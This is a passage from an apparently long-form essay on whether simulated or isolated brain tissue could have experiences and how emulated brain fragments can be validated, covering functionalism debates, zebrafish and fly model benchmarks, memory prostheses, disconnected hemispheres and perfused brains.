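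Functionalists can agree that a full replay feels nothing. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) compares such a replay to a "trace player", which stores the outputs of one run and displays them in order. It would display the same outputs whatever the input, so it lacks the counterfactual responses that make something a computation.

That deals with steps 2 and 3, where the clamps cause some of the activity. Step 4 is harder. A functionalist could accept the conclusion, since a car with cut brake lines is different from other cars even though it drives like them until somebody brakes. But the comparison is limited, because a car's safety depends on what would happen, while a pain seems to depend on what is happening now.

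One could instead deny that the clamps are part of the system. The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a similar problem in 1989 with Olympia, an imaginary machine with spare parts that would move only if its input were different. Kanai and Ma answer that parts that stay idle during the actual run don't belong to a system's organisation. The clamps are idle in step 4, so by this rule the subject's experience should be unaffected. But Kanai and Ma also require a system's states to respond lawfully to interference, and the neurons' voltages don't when the clamps are on. The verdict depends on where one draws the system's boundary, and Gidon and colleagues put the clamps inside it because changing the light reveals the clamps' effect.

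So the argument makes functionalism look stranger but doesn't refute it. Step 4 matters little in practice, since nobody runs cortical models with a clamp on every neuron.

### Whether software can feel at all

The traditional case for functionalism is a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons, one at a time, with electronic parts that send the same signals. *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (Özkural, 2018) contrasts two answers. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that nothing would change for the person, while the philosopher John Searle thought that the experience would gradually vanish. If Searle were right, the person would still insist that everything felt normal. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that it is hard to see how experience could fade along with the person's ability to notice the change. But Özkural finds a gap in Moravec's functionalist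 answer. Psychedelic drugs and anaesthetics alter experience by altering the brain's chemistry, so parts that copied only the electrical signals might leave something out.

Searle defends a form of biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on the causal powers of living tissue. In his best-known argument, someone in a room answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. Searle concluded that following formal rules isn't enough for understanding. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a more recent version that emphasises metabolism and the way organisms keep themselves alive. *Life as Plasmas* (Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about what could count as alive. Anyone can suspend a simulation indefinitely and lose nothing, whereas a self-maintaining physical system falls apart when its energy supply stops. That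 difference is real, but it isn't obvious why being able to pause a simulation should affect what happens while it runs.

A simpler and common form of the objection is that a simulated brain doesn't make a computer conscious, just as a simulated storm doesn't make it wet. Kanai and Ma argue that this fails as a general objection, because calling something a simulation only means that an observer reads its states as standing for something else. If functionalism is true, consciousness depends on whether the machine itself has the relevant causal organisation. Kanai and Ma call this "intrinsic realization", which is close to what Zanichelli and colleagues call emulation.

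Their example is a tiny system with two binary variables, x and y, an input u, and x as its output. At each step

x′ = y  and  y′ = x XOR u

where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two terms is 1. One could build this from two memory registers that keep overwriting each other, from a long chain that uses fresh parts for every step, or from a table that lists the right output for every history of inputs. For inputs no longer than the chain, all three give the same outputs, but they respond differently to interference. In the first machine, one can hold the y register at 1 and change everything that follows. In the chain one would have to hold a different part at each step, and the table may have nothing that corresponds to y.

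By this standard the digital twin of mouse visual cortex, which doesn't copy the mouse's connections, is a poor candidate. The Blue Brain cortex is a better one, because an experimenter can interfere with its parts and follow the consequences. Kanai and Ma leave open whether an ordinary computer running it has the right organisation, but according to integrated information theory it does not.

Their main theorem is that if consciousness depends on a system's intrinsic causal organisation, and a machine realises the same organisation as a conscious brain, then the machine has the same conscious properties. As they acknowledge, this follows almost immediately from the definitions. They show that an opponent has to name what a simulation is missing, and can't just say that it "is not the real thing". They don't claim to have shown that consciousness is computational.

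Seth suggests that metabolism may contribute to experience beyond powering the brain's computations. Functionalists then need a reason to think it doesn't, and nobody has a decisive one.

The two camps may be closer than they seem. Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024), in *Is artificial consciousness achievable?*, cite the philosopher Rosa Cao's argument that a function as complex and integrated as consciousness tightly constrains the parts that perform it, down to fine details. If she is right, a functionalist could agree that very few materials can support consciousness. A functionalist could also doubt that a network of point neurons is conscious, while taking a network of neurons with branches and ion channels more seriously. Farisco and colleagues rule out replicating human consciousness with current AI, but not a profoundly different kind of consciousness.

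For a simulated fragment, the chance of consciousness is thus the product of two others:

P(conscious) = P(software can feel) × P(this fragment is conscious, if software can feel)

Isolating a circuit can lower the chance that a particular simulation has experiences if software can have them, but not the chance that software can have them at all. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 researchers and forecasters, whose median estimate that a computer system could in principle have experiences was 90%. Respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to be capable of it. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who take the idea seriously. Someone who said 10% instead would put the risk from every simulation one-ninth as high, but could still agree about which fragments are riskier than others. A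 biological naturalist who is certain that software can't feel would consider a simulated whole brain as safe as a simulated slice, and would see no risk for isolation to reduce.

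## Whether testing the parts shows that the whole will be right

A fragment that carries little welfare risk is of no use for building a whole brain unless it still works correctly after modellers connect it to other fragments. This is hard to judge from an isolated run. Romani and colleagues' model of CA1, for example, needed an outside rhythm to produce regular theta, so someone who had seen it run only in isolation couldn't have said whether the model was wrong or just lacked input from the rest of the brain.

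Modellers can check a fragment at four levels. They can compare its single cells with real ones, predict the circuit's activity under stimuli that they didn't use to build the model, predict how the circuit responds when they silence or stimulate some of its cells, or replace living tissue with the model and see whether the rest of the brain still works.

Tests of single cells are the most routine. An experimenter injects current into a neuron in a slice and records the voltage, and the modeller adjusts the simulated neuron's ion channels until it fires similarly. Modellers used to do this by hand, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, many switched to genetic algorithms. These make random variants of the model, keep those whose spike rate and shape come closest to the average of real cells, and vary those again. A simulated neuron that passes responds correctly to an injected current,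 but in a circuit thousands of synapses drive it at once, at different places on its branches.

### Predicting the activity of a whole fish brain

The most ambitious test of circuit activity covers a whole small brain. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025), in *ZAPBench*, recorded a larval zebrafish for two hours under nine visual conditions, including a drifting pattern that it tried to swim against. Their microscope captured the glow of a calcium-sensitive protein in 71,721 neurons about once every 0.9 seconds. A model receives either 4 or 256 time steps of this activity and has to predict the next 32, about half a minute. Its score is the mean absolute error

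MAE = (1/N) Σ |predicted activity − recorded activity|

where the sum runs over all N neurons. Modellers train on eight of the conditions and keep the ninth entirely for testing.

Two crude methods serve as baselines. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average, and the other replays the neuron's usual response to that point in the stimulus. Most models beat both on average, but with the short history, only 53 of 120 runs beat the replay method at 32 steps ahead. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a model, written by an AI system, that outperformed every earlier entry except when predicting a single step ahead. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports a next-step error below 0.02, but this is for spike probabilities in other recordings, so it isn't comparable with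 ZAPBench scores.

With the long history, a model that predicted each neuron from its own past alone did about as well as models that could use every neuron. This is the most important result for joining parts, because it means a model can score well on ZAPBench without representing any effect of one neuron on another, and those effects must be right when two circuits are joined. Nobody knows the best possible score, because some of the fish's brain activity is random.

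### Right predictions from the wrong circuit

No real fish's neural circuit is fully known, so Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, tested modelling methods on a simulated fish whose circuit they could inspect completely. Its 36 units run from early visual areas to the command centres for swimming. An AI-guided search wrote programs to predict the units' activity under three kinds of visual motion. The best program was almost ten times as accurate as standard forecasting methods, but it did badly on a fourth, unseen kind of motion.

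The team found out why by measuring how strongly each unit influenced the others. In the true circuit, a layer of 24 units takes its activity from the layer before it, and the 24 are not connected to each other. The program had added recurrent connections within that layer and used them as a memory in place of the sensory input. When the team supplied the search with the connections that existed, but not their strengths, the best program did much better on the new motion, and its error in the influence of one unit on another was more than 30 times smaller.

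A correct model can also fail. When the team ran the true circuit without its sensory input, the circuit's activity died away, and it scored worse than a prediction that nothing would change. So a low score for an isolated fragment may only mean that the modeller left out its inputs.

The invented connections also matter for welfare. Someone applying recurrent processing theory would have checked that program for recurrence and found it in a layer where the original has none. Another program might lack recurrence that the animal has. If all we know about a model is that it predicts well, we can't use the animal's anatomy to judge what the model might feel.

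A wiring diagram doesn't remove the problem completely. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) examined 50 models of the fruit fly's visual system, all with the same wiring between 64 cell types and trained to judge how a scene is moving. Training gave each model different values for its 734 free parameters. Living flies detect motion with cells called T4 and T5. When Dhawan silenced these cells in the models, 40 could still judge the motion in at most two of eight test clips, but the other ten could do so in three or more. Dhawan also showed the models a stationary pattern of brightness gradients that makes real flies turn. For each of the pattern's two versions, three of the 50 models responded as a fly would, but none did so for both.

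*FlyHack* also cites a more encouraging result by Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), who found that recordings from a small, well-chosen set of neurons can determine much of what the wiring alone does not. *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics* (2026) argues that researchers should test models on disturbances they did not use to fit them, which is easier with a slice than with a whole animal.

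### Memory prostheses as replacement parts

The closest thing to a replacement test is a medical device, the hippocampal prosthesis, which does part of the hippocampus's work when the tissue can't. Theodore Berger, Robert Hampson and their colleagues have spent years building these prostheses.

Signals normally pass through the hippocampus from the dentate gyrus to CA3 and then to CA1. *Nonlinear dynamical model based control of in vitro hippocampal output* describes a design for bypassing a damaged CA3 in a slice. Electrodes record from the dentate gyrus, a model predicts the output CA1 would produce if CA3 were intact, and other electrodes stimulate CA1 to produce that output.

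In rats, the team put a model between CA3 and CA1. For each CA1 neuron it calculates

w = u + a + ε

where u is the combined effect of recent CA3 spikes, a is the after-effect of the neuron's own spikes and ε is noise. When w crosses a threshold, the model registers a spike and the device stimulates CA1. The researchers chemically disabled the natural connection in rats that had learned a memory task. According to the review *Memory Prosthesis*, these rats succeeded less than half the time without the device and over 90% of the time with it.

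The team then tried a similar model in people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in the hippocampus. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) reports that their short-term memory improved by 35% to 37% over baseline. But these patients still had a hippocampus, which the device assisted rather than replaced. A later paper from the same laboratories, *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, says that a true prosthesis would have to replace the output of the hippocampus as well as bypass the damage.

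Results with a simpler method were mixed. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) gave 14 patients fixed patterns of stimulation, one for each of five categories of picture, such as animals or tools. Memory changed significantly in 22.4% of combinations of patient and category, and it improved almost twice as often as it got worse. Among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, the figure was 37.9%, and improvements outnumbered declines by more than four to one. Roeder and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns they derived were not very accurate.

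The rat result is impressive, and it is much stronger evidence than a good prediction score because living tissue had to use the model's output. Still, it covers only one connection and one task. The model reproduces what goes in and out of the connection without copying the cells in between, so it is a simulation rather than an emulation, and its success is little evidence of whether an emulation of CA3 would have the right internal dynamics. The rest of the brain may also adapt to an imperfect part, as people learn to understand speech through a cochlear implant. However, the review *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* reports that patterns from the model worked significantly better than random stimulation of the same strength and frequency, so the benefit did not come from stimulation alone.

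*In vitro large-scale experimental and theoretical studies* describes a plan closer to what the component-first approach needs. The plan was to grow a network of several connected modules in a dish, destroy one, and connect a computer model in its place, with signals running both ways.

### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

In 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, and released a video of the brain controlling a virtual fly. Two weeks later Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington posted a reply, *The digital sphinx*, in which they connected a worm's brain to a fly's body and got the body to walk.

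1. They simulated the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*. The number of synapses in the connectome set the strength of each connection, and the neurotransmitter set whether it was excitatory or inhibitory.
2. They took a physical model of a fly's body with 42 actuators in its six legs and 148 sensors for the angles and movement of its joints and body.
3. They fed the sensor signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. A worm neuron that normally detects a chemical might receive the angle of a fly's knee.
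4. They trained an artificial neural network, the "motor decoder", to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. The training used deep reinforcement learning, which rewarded the system for matching the recorded joint movements of real flies.

They trained only the decoder and left the worm's connections as they were. The resulting model walked very realistically, with lifelike joint angles and coordination between the legs. The worm's neurons fired in regular cycles, but only because the stepping legs were driving them through the sensors. Brunton and colleagues call the model scientifically meaningless. Worms don't have legs, and a fly has more leg motor neurons than the worm has neurons in total.

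They also say that a randomly connected network could have done the worm's job equally well, since all the learning took place in the decoder, but they didn't test this. The journal *eLife* published the work with its reviews in August 2026. One reviewer mainly objected to this omission and asked for versions with a random network, with the worm's connections shuffled, and with some simpler system in place of the worm. Another reviewer pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm's circuit might have contributed something useful. In its overall assessment, *eLife* called the work "valuable" and the evidence for its basic claim "solid", which rank just below "important" and "convincing" on the journal's scales. It also asked for more extensive analyses and a better description of the methods.

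Eon had also used deep reinforcement learning to join a connectome of the fly's brain, part of its visual system and a model of its body. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network might walk if someone connected it to the body this way. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and one of Zanichelli's co-authors, partly agreed, saying the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

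The experiment raises a problem for judging emulations by behaviour. Zador and colleagues have proposed an "embodied Turing test", which an emulated animal would pass if nobody could tell its behaviour from the real animal's, regardless of its internal workings. The sphinx can only walk, so it would fail a demanding version of that test, but it shows that a trained connection between two parts can hide that one of them is wrong. Modellers who find that two emulated fragments don't work together will be tempted to train an adapter between them, and the adapter may then perform functions that the fragments should perform themselves.

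A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* asked how its makers could have known the model was useless if they hadn't built it to be useless. A partial answer is to copy the connections between parts from anatomy and not train them. If some training is unavoidable, modellers should repeat it with a scrambled version of the fragment. If the scrambled version does just as well, the original's success is no evidence that the fragment is right.

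### Why a part that passes alone may fail when joined

Even a fragment that passes fair tests on its own can go wrong when it is connected to other parts. One reason is that different settings can produce the same output. The best-known evidence comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that moves a crab's stomach. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004) simulated a small circuit from it with a huge range of ion-channel densities and synapse strengths, and found that very different combinations gave almost the same rhythm.

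A toy example shows why this matters when circuits are joined. Suppose a circuit multiplies its input in two stages. In one model the stages multiply by 2 and then by 3, and in another by 6 and then by 1. Both models output six times the input, so no test of the isolated circuit's output can distinguish them. If a neighbouring circuit then adds 1 between the stages, an input of 1 produces (2 + 1) × 3 = 9 in the first model and (6 + 1) × 1 = 7 in the second, so at most one of the models can be right.

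Errors can also feed on one another. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that fragments A and B each make a new error of 2% at every time step and carry over half of their existing error. Alone, each one's error follows

e′ = 0.5e + 0.02

and settles at 4%, which might well pass a test. Now connect them, so that each also picks up a fraction c of the other's error. If both errors are in the same direction, then

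e′ = (0.5 + c)e + 0.02

| Strength of connection, c | What happens to the error |
|---|---|
| 0 (separate) | Settles at 4% |
| 0.2 | Settles at about 7% |
| 0.4 | Settles at 20% |
| 0.6 | Passes 40% after 10 steps and 100% after 17, and keeps growing |
| −0.3 (inhibitory) | Settles at 2.5% |

Neither fragment changes internally in any of these cases. Real neurons have a maximum firing rate, so the error couldn't grow forever. The last row also shows that the right kind of feedback can make the pair more accurate than either part was alone. Zanichelli and colleagues note that Sandberg and Bostrom proposed tolerating errors smaller than the brain's own variation from one trial to the next. That standard is sensible for a finished emulation, but a fragment that meets it in isolation may not meet it once it is joined to another.

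Neuromodulators cause a different problem, because they often reach a circuit from outside it. When experimenters cut the nerve that carries them to the crab's stomatogastric ganglion, the rhythm usually slows or stops. An emulated brainstem would vary CA1's dose of acetylcholine from moment to moment, and would release other modulators whose effects Romani and colleagues' model doesn't include.

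A circuit's function also depends on the other parts it interacts with. Some neurons in the crab can switch from one stomach rhythm to another, depending on which modulators are present. Place cells in CA1 likewise need signals from a moving animal. Functions like these can't be tested until the parts are together.

### Fewer trial runs, or a worse first one

Good tests of parts would reduce the number of whole brains that a team has to run and discard. Suppose, again for illustration, that a brain consists of ten fragments and that each has an independent 95% chance of working correctly once joined. The chance that all ten work is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so a team that started afresh after each failure would need 1.7 attempts on average. If each fragment had an 80% chance, the whole would work only 11% of the time, and the team would need more than nine attempts. Real teams would probably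 need fewer because they learn from their failures, but each failed attempt could produce one of the defective minds that Koene worries about discarding.

If the tests are poor, the first system with everything it needs to feel something may also malfunction. It would not necessarily suffer, since a network stuck in seizure-like bursts may feel nothing. It would be much worse if arousal and pain worked but the circuits that normally dampen pain did not. The animal's behaviour might not reveal this if the modellers had trained an adapter to make the body walk properly, because the adapter could do so whatever state the brain was in.

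As a precaution, researchers can join fragments a few at a time and compare each combination with living tissue that contains the same parts. This works well at first, since a slice of hippocampus can include both CA3 and CA1. It gets harder as the model grows, because the only proper comparison for a nearly complete mouse brain is a living mouse, and nobody can record most of a mouse's neurons at once. The tests are therefore weakest for the last joins, when the welfare risk is probably highest.

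Researchers could use larval zebrafish to find out how much this matters. They could divide a model of the fish's brain into parts, test each part separately, then join them and see whether the scores of the parts predicted the score of the whole. ZAPBench already provides the recordings, and its makers are mapping the wiring of the same fish, although they had not released the map as of February 2026. The experiment would require running an emulated fish brain, perhaps many times and with faults in it, but if tests of parts can't be trusted, it would be better to learn that with a fish than with a mouse.

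## Living cortex cut off from the rest of the brain

To stop severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes disconnect an entire hemisphere of a child's brain and leave it in the skull with its blood supply intact. The disconnected tissue stays alive and is far larger than a laboratory slice. Bayne, Seth and Massimini asked in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020) whether such tissue could still have experiences. They define an island of awareness as a conscious system that receives no sensory input and can't express anything through movement.

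People sometimes come close to this condition. At certain doses, the anaesthetic ketamine blocks signals from the senses and from inside the body, yet some patients have vivid, even terrifying experiences. Severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, which damages the nerves outside the brain, can paralyse patients so completely that they appear brain-dead. Some who recovered remembered being vividly conscious while paralysed. Losing input and output therefore doesn't by itself end experience, which weakens Farahany and Greely's reasons for calling consciousness in brain slices "extremely remote". But these patients still had a whole brain, and we know about their experiences only because they could talk afterwards.

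### Three candidate islands

Bayne and colleagues consider brains kept alive outside the body, disconnected hemispheres, and organoids, which are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. A brain outside the body can keep its thalamus and brainstem, while a disconnected hemisphere has lost its links to both, although it developed inside a body with working senses. An organoid has never had contact with the world, which may be a reason to doubt that it could be conscious. Anyone who thinks consciousness extends into the body and its surroundings would rule out all three.

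How much losing the arousal system matters to a disconnected hemisphere depends on what that system does for the cortex. It might cause consciousness as lightning causes a forest fire, in which case something else, such as electrical or chemical stimulation, could do the same job. Or it might be part of the physical basis of consciousness, so that nothing done to the cortex alone could replace it. A disconnected hemisphere could then never be an island of awareness, though a whole brain outside the body still could. Similarly, a simulated cortex with the right background input might be enough for experience if the arousal system is only a cause, but modellers would have to add an arousal system if it is part of the physical basis.

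An island of cortex can't answer questions, so Bayne and colleagues propose looking for complexity in its activity. They favour the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which scores the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse and has detected consciousness in people who were dreaming or under ketamine. Researchers can also measure the complexity of spontaneous brain waves. Even a perfect detector of this kind would show only that a system was having experiences, not whether they were pleasant or unpleasant, which is what one would most want to know to judge its welfare.

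In *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?* (2020), Cecconi, Laureys and Annen doubted that the detector would work and compared it to a thermometer. A person with a temperature of 40°C is ill, but many healthy birds are that warm, so a threshold validated on people would misdiagnose a bird. Slices of visual cortex score about 0.2 on a version of PCI, which would suggest unconsciousness in a person. Nobody knows what that score means in a slice, and the scale can't be calibrated on a system that will never report anything. Cecconi and colleagues also asked whether a complex island would feel that its experiences were its own, which they think may be necessary for suffering.

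In a published reply to Cecconi and colleagues, Bayne and colleagues agreed that scores from slices and people are not directly comparable, but argued that anyone who believes animals are conscious also relies on signs validated in humans. This is a fair point, although unlike islands, animals behave. Bayne and colleagues added that islands are made of neurons, like ordinary brains, so there is no doubt about whether the material can support consciousness. That argument doesn't apply to a simulated fragment, as they acknowledged when they contrasted living islands with AI systems on silicon.

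### Inside a disconnected hemisphere

In a hemispherotomy, surgeons cut the white matter that links the diseased hemisphere to the brainstem, the thalamus, other deep structures and the opposite hemisphere. The isolation is sometimes incomplete because fibres that carry smell and a few connections near the base of the brain may survive. The other hemisphere remains connected to the body, and the patient is clearly conscious.

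The best evidence on electrical activity in the isolated side comes from Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*. They found ten children at a Milan hospital with usable scalp recordings (EEGs) from before and after surgery. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and the rear part of one in the other three. The children were awake during the recordings, and the post-surgery recordings were made seven months to almost three years after the operation.

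The main measure was the spectral exponent, β. The power P of an EEG falls as the frequency f rises, roughly as

P(f) ∝ f^β

with β below zero. If β is −2, halving the frequency gives four times the power, and if β is −3, it gives eight times the power. A more negative exponent therefore means that slow activity dominates, as it does in deep sleep and under most anaesthetics.

After surgery, the exponent was more negative on the isolated side in all ten children. The team compared the results with recordings from 44 healthy children who had napped in a clinic. The connected side matched the healthy children's waking recordings, while the isolated side fell between N2 and N3, the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep. Before the operation, the same diseased cortex had looked more like the lightest stage of sleep, so disease probably explains some of the slowing but not most of it.

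The connected hemisphere had also lost its links to the disconnected one, yet its activity didn't slow significantly. Colombo and colleagues conclude that the slowing comes mainly from losing input from below the cortex. This suggests that adding a simulated thalamus and brainstem would change a simulated fragment's state more than adding a second piece of cortex.

However, the isolated cortex's activity differed from ordinary sleep. Its slow waves were smaller and longer than those of sleeping children, and it lacked spindles, short bursts of faster waves that the thalamus generates during sleep.

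Slow waves do not always prevent experience, though they could plausibly do so. During each wave, cortical neurons briefly fall silent together, which interrupts the circulation of signals that many theories consider necessary for consciousness. But people woken from non-REM sleep often say they were dreaming. Colombo and colleagues cite three studies in which sleepers reported no experience on 22% to 50% of awakenings, and a large survey that puts the figure at about 70% for N3, the deepest stage. Even at 70%, some experience preceded roughly three in ten awakenings. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, can be awake and conscious with very strong slow waves.

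Two findings make experience in the isolated hemisphere less likely than the sleep figures suggest. Sleepers tend to report nothing when their slow waves are small, shallow and local, and the waves after hemispherotomy seem to be similar, though confirming this would require denser electrodes. In a separate case, doctors placed electrodes inside a disconnected piece of frontal lobe and found burst suppression, in which short bursts of activity interrupt long silences. This is typical of very deep anaesthesia and coma.

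### Why brain scans seem to disagree

Functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen, gives more support to the possibility of islands of awareness. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) scanned two boys about three years after surgery. Average blood flow in the isolated hemisphere was 37% of the healthy average in one boy and 76% in the other, but activity in regions that normally work together still rose and fell together.

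The team then used a classifier on the older boy, aged 17. They had trained it to separate 26 adults in a minimally conscious state, who showed some purposeful behaviour, from 19 in a vegetative state, who showed only reflexes. It gave the connected hemisphere a 0.96 probability of being in the minimally conscious group, and the isolated hemisphere 0.65. Colombo and colleagues say this aligns the isolated hemisphere with minimally conscious patients, but Blauwblomme and colleagues place it closer to the vegetative group in their own figure caption.

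I would put very little weight on either description.

The classifier had only two categories, and neither was for healthy people, so it labelled one teenager's working hemisphere "minimally conscious", even though the teenager attended an ordinary high school and spoke three languages.

In the largest study, *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (2026), Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues scanned 26 patients and 24 healthy people. They looked for the default-mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people daydream or remember. Most of the isolated hemispheres had too much damage in these regions, so the team could analyse only eight. In those eight, activity in a region near the back of the network still rose and fell with activity in one near the front, and the strength of this link didn't differ significantly from that in healthy people. In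 a healthy brain, certain other regions become less active when the network becomes more active. This pattern was weaker in the isolated hemispheres.

With only eight hemispheres, the team could easily have missed a real difference. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that the linked regions also lie near the midline, where smoothing the images could have let in some signal from the healthy side. Blood flow can also look like a connection between regions. Blauwblomme and colleagues saw an apparent connection between the younger boy's cerebellum and isolated cortex, but it disappeared when they removed the signal from a large vein.

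The network's survival in an isolated hemisphere would be little evidence of experience if it can also persist in an unconscious person. Bauer and colleagues call the network necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, and cite studies in which it broke down under propofol and ketamine. Colombo and colleagues cite others in which it persisted through coma, general anaesthesia and deep sleep. Both sets of findings can be right, since the studies used different drugs and doses, and a weakened network may still be detectable.

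It may not be necessary either. People under ketamine often have vivid dreams, and psychedelic drugs can disrupt the network during intense experiences.

The scans and the EEGs also cover different timescales. Bauer and colleagues analysed fluctuations lasting about 12 seconds to two minutes, whereas the slow waves in the Milan recordings last between half a second and two seconds. A hemisphere could fall silent every second or so while its average activity still drifted up and down in the usual networks. The studies therefore don't contradict each other, and the EEG is the better guide to whether the hemisphere is in a wake-like state. The EEG evidence makes experience in the isolated hemisphere unlikely, but not unlikely enough to ignore. Both Colombo's and Bauer's teams suggest testing these hemispheres with magnetic pulses, but stimulating seizure-prone tissue is risky.

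### The same rhythm in slabs and slices

Much smaller pieces of cortex also produce slow waves. *The Slow Oscillation in Cortical and Thalamic Networks* describes neurons that alternate between "up" states, when they receive a barrage of input and fire, and "down" states, when they are mostly quiet. The rhythm continues after damage to the thalamus and to the fibres between the hemispheres, so the cortex can generate it alone.

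In *Origin of Slow Cortical Oscillations in Deafferented Cortical Slabs* (2000), Timofeev, Grenier and colleagues studied slabs of cortex that they had cut off from the surrounding brain in anaesthetised cats. A slab of 10 by 6 millimetres became active only once every 10 to 33 seconds. A larger isolated area, 30 by 20 millimetres, produced about one wave per second, a rhythm close to that of intact cortex in speed and regularity.

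They propose that chance events in single neurons occasionally set off activity that spreads through the network. A larger slab has more places where this can happen. The second slab has ten times the area of the first, so if every square millimetre were equally likely to start a wave, it should produce ten times as many waves, or one every 1 to 3 seconds. This rough estimate ignores the recovery time after each wave, but it is about right.

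Slices in a dish show similar activity. *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex* (2021) reports slow waves in 69 slices of visual cortex, averaging one every four seconds. Cutting a slice in two produced two independent rhythms. Compte (2003) explains that slices produce the rhythm in a fluid whose ion levels are closer to the brain's than those of the traditional laboratory fluid, so the rhythm isn't just a product of an unnatural fluid.

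### Whole brains on pumps

Unlike isolated cortex, a brain outside the body can keep its own arousal system. In 2019 Zvonimir Vrselja and colleagues at Yale connected pig brains to a system called BrainEx, up to four hours after the animals had died. For several hours, the system pumped fluid carrying oxygen and nutrients through the brains. This restored circulation in the small blood vessels, many cell functions and some spontaneous synaptic activity. The team saw no EEG activity across the brain, but the fluid contained a drug that suppresses neurons, so the result doesn't show what the brains could have done without the drug. Earlier researchers had kept guinea pig brains alive at low temperatures without such drugs, and signals still passed through circuits of several synapses.

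Bayne and colleagues imagined repeating the Yale experiment at body temperature with no drug to suppress the neurons. If organised activity appeared, they wrote, the question of consciousness would arise immediately. *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* (2024) describes a similar experiment. The researchers perfused isolated brains at body temperature with a fluid based on whole blood, and found that adding a liver to the circuit helped preserve the brains' electrical activity. These brains are much more serious candidates for experience than a slice, although electrical activity alone doesn't imply experience, since a brain under deep anaesthesia has it too.

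Companies now do similar work with human brains. Irzyk (2026), in *This Week In Science*, reports that Bexorg, a company that grew out of Yale, pumps oxygenated fluid through brains from people who donated their bodies to science. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reported a total of more than 700 brains by June 2026. According to Irzyk, the brains show minimal coordinated firing, and the company keeps them under anaesthetic to reduce their activity further. This precaution is sensible and sacrifices little, because Bexorg doesn't need the brains to be awake.

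### Why a simulated cortex need not be asleep

For Sandberg's principle of analogy, a disconnected hemisphere is a better living counterpart to the Fugaku mouse cortex than a slice is, because the hemisphere and the simulated cortex both have a large expanse of cortex without a thalamus or brainstem. The living hemisphere seems to be in a state like deep sleep, so one might conclude that the simulated cortex is too.

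Living cortex becomes sleep-like when it loses its usual input, but modellers routinely supply a substitute. *Common resting brain dynamics indicate a possible mechanism underlying zolpidem response* gives typical figures. Neurons in a fully isolated slab sit at about −70 millivolts, and the slab's main rhythm is about 1 cycle per second. In awake, connected cortex, neurons average between −65 and −55 millivolts, only 5 to 15 millivolts higher, and the main rhythm is 8 to 12 cycles per second. In the point-neuron equation, a steady current I raises the resting voltage by R·I, where R is the neuron's resistance. A neuron with a resistance of 100 megaohms therefore needs 0.1 nanoamps to rise by 10 millivolts, which a modeller can supply to every neuron with one line of code.

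*Sleep waves in a large‐scale corticothalamic model* (2023) simulated a cortical column with no thalamus attached, yet the column produced weak, irregular activity with no slow rhythm when the modellers set the potassium leak low. Potassium leaking out of a neuron holds its voltage down, and in a living brain acetylcholine from the arousal system reduces the leak. Lowering calcium had a similar effect on the Blue Brain column.

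A living slab of cortex generates its own sleep-like slow waves, but not every model does. Isbister and colleagues' simulated cortex was silent until they added background input.

Irregular firing doesn't make a simulated cortex conscious, but the simulation's settings matter a great deal if the arousal system causes consciousness without being part of it. In that case, steady stimulation might be enough to bring an isolated hemisphere back to consciousness. Surgeons have good reason not to try this on a child with epilepsy, but modellers do something similar whenever they simulate an isolated cortex in its awake regime.

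Modellers could take the same precaution as Bexorg and keep the simulated cortex in a slow, sleep-like rhythm. This would suit studies of sleep, anaesthesia or the spread of seizures, but it would be no use for studying how an awake animal sees or feels touch, which is what most of these models are for.

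## Neural organoids and cultured neurons that play games

Nerve tissue grown in a dish, unlike a disconnected hemisphere, has never been part of a body, and it is much closer in size to the circuits that modellers simulate. Researchers have also begun to grow brain regions separately, join them, and connect living neurons to a simulated world, much as the component-first approach would do in software.

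### How researchers grow the tissue

Most of this work starts with induced pluripotent stem cells, which are ordinary cells, often from skin, that researchers have returned to a state where they can become almost any tissue. To make a neural organoid, researchers let these cells gather into a ball and add chemicals that steer them towards becoming nerve tissue. A Japanese group first grew three-dimensional cortical tissue from human stem cells in 2008.

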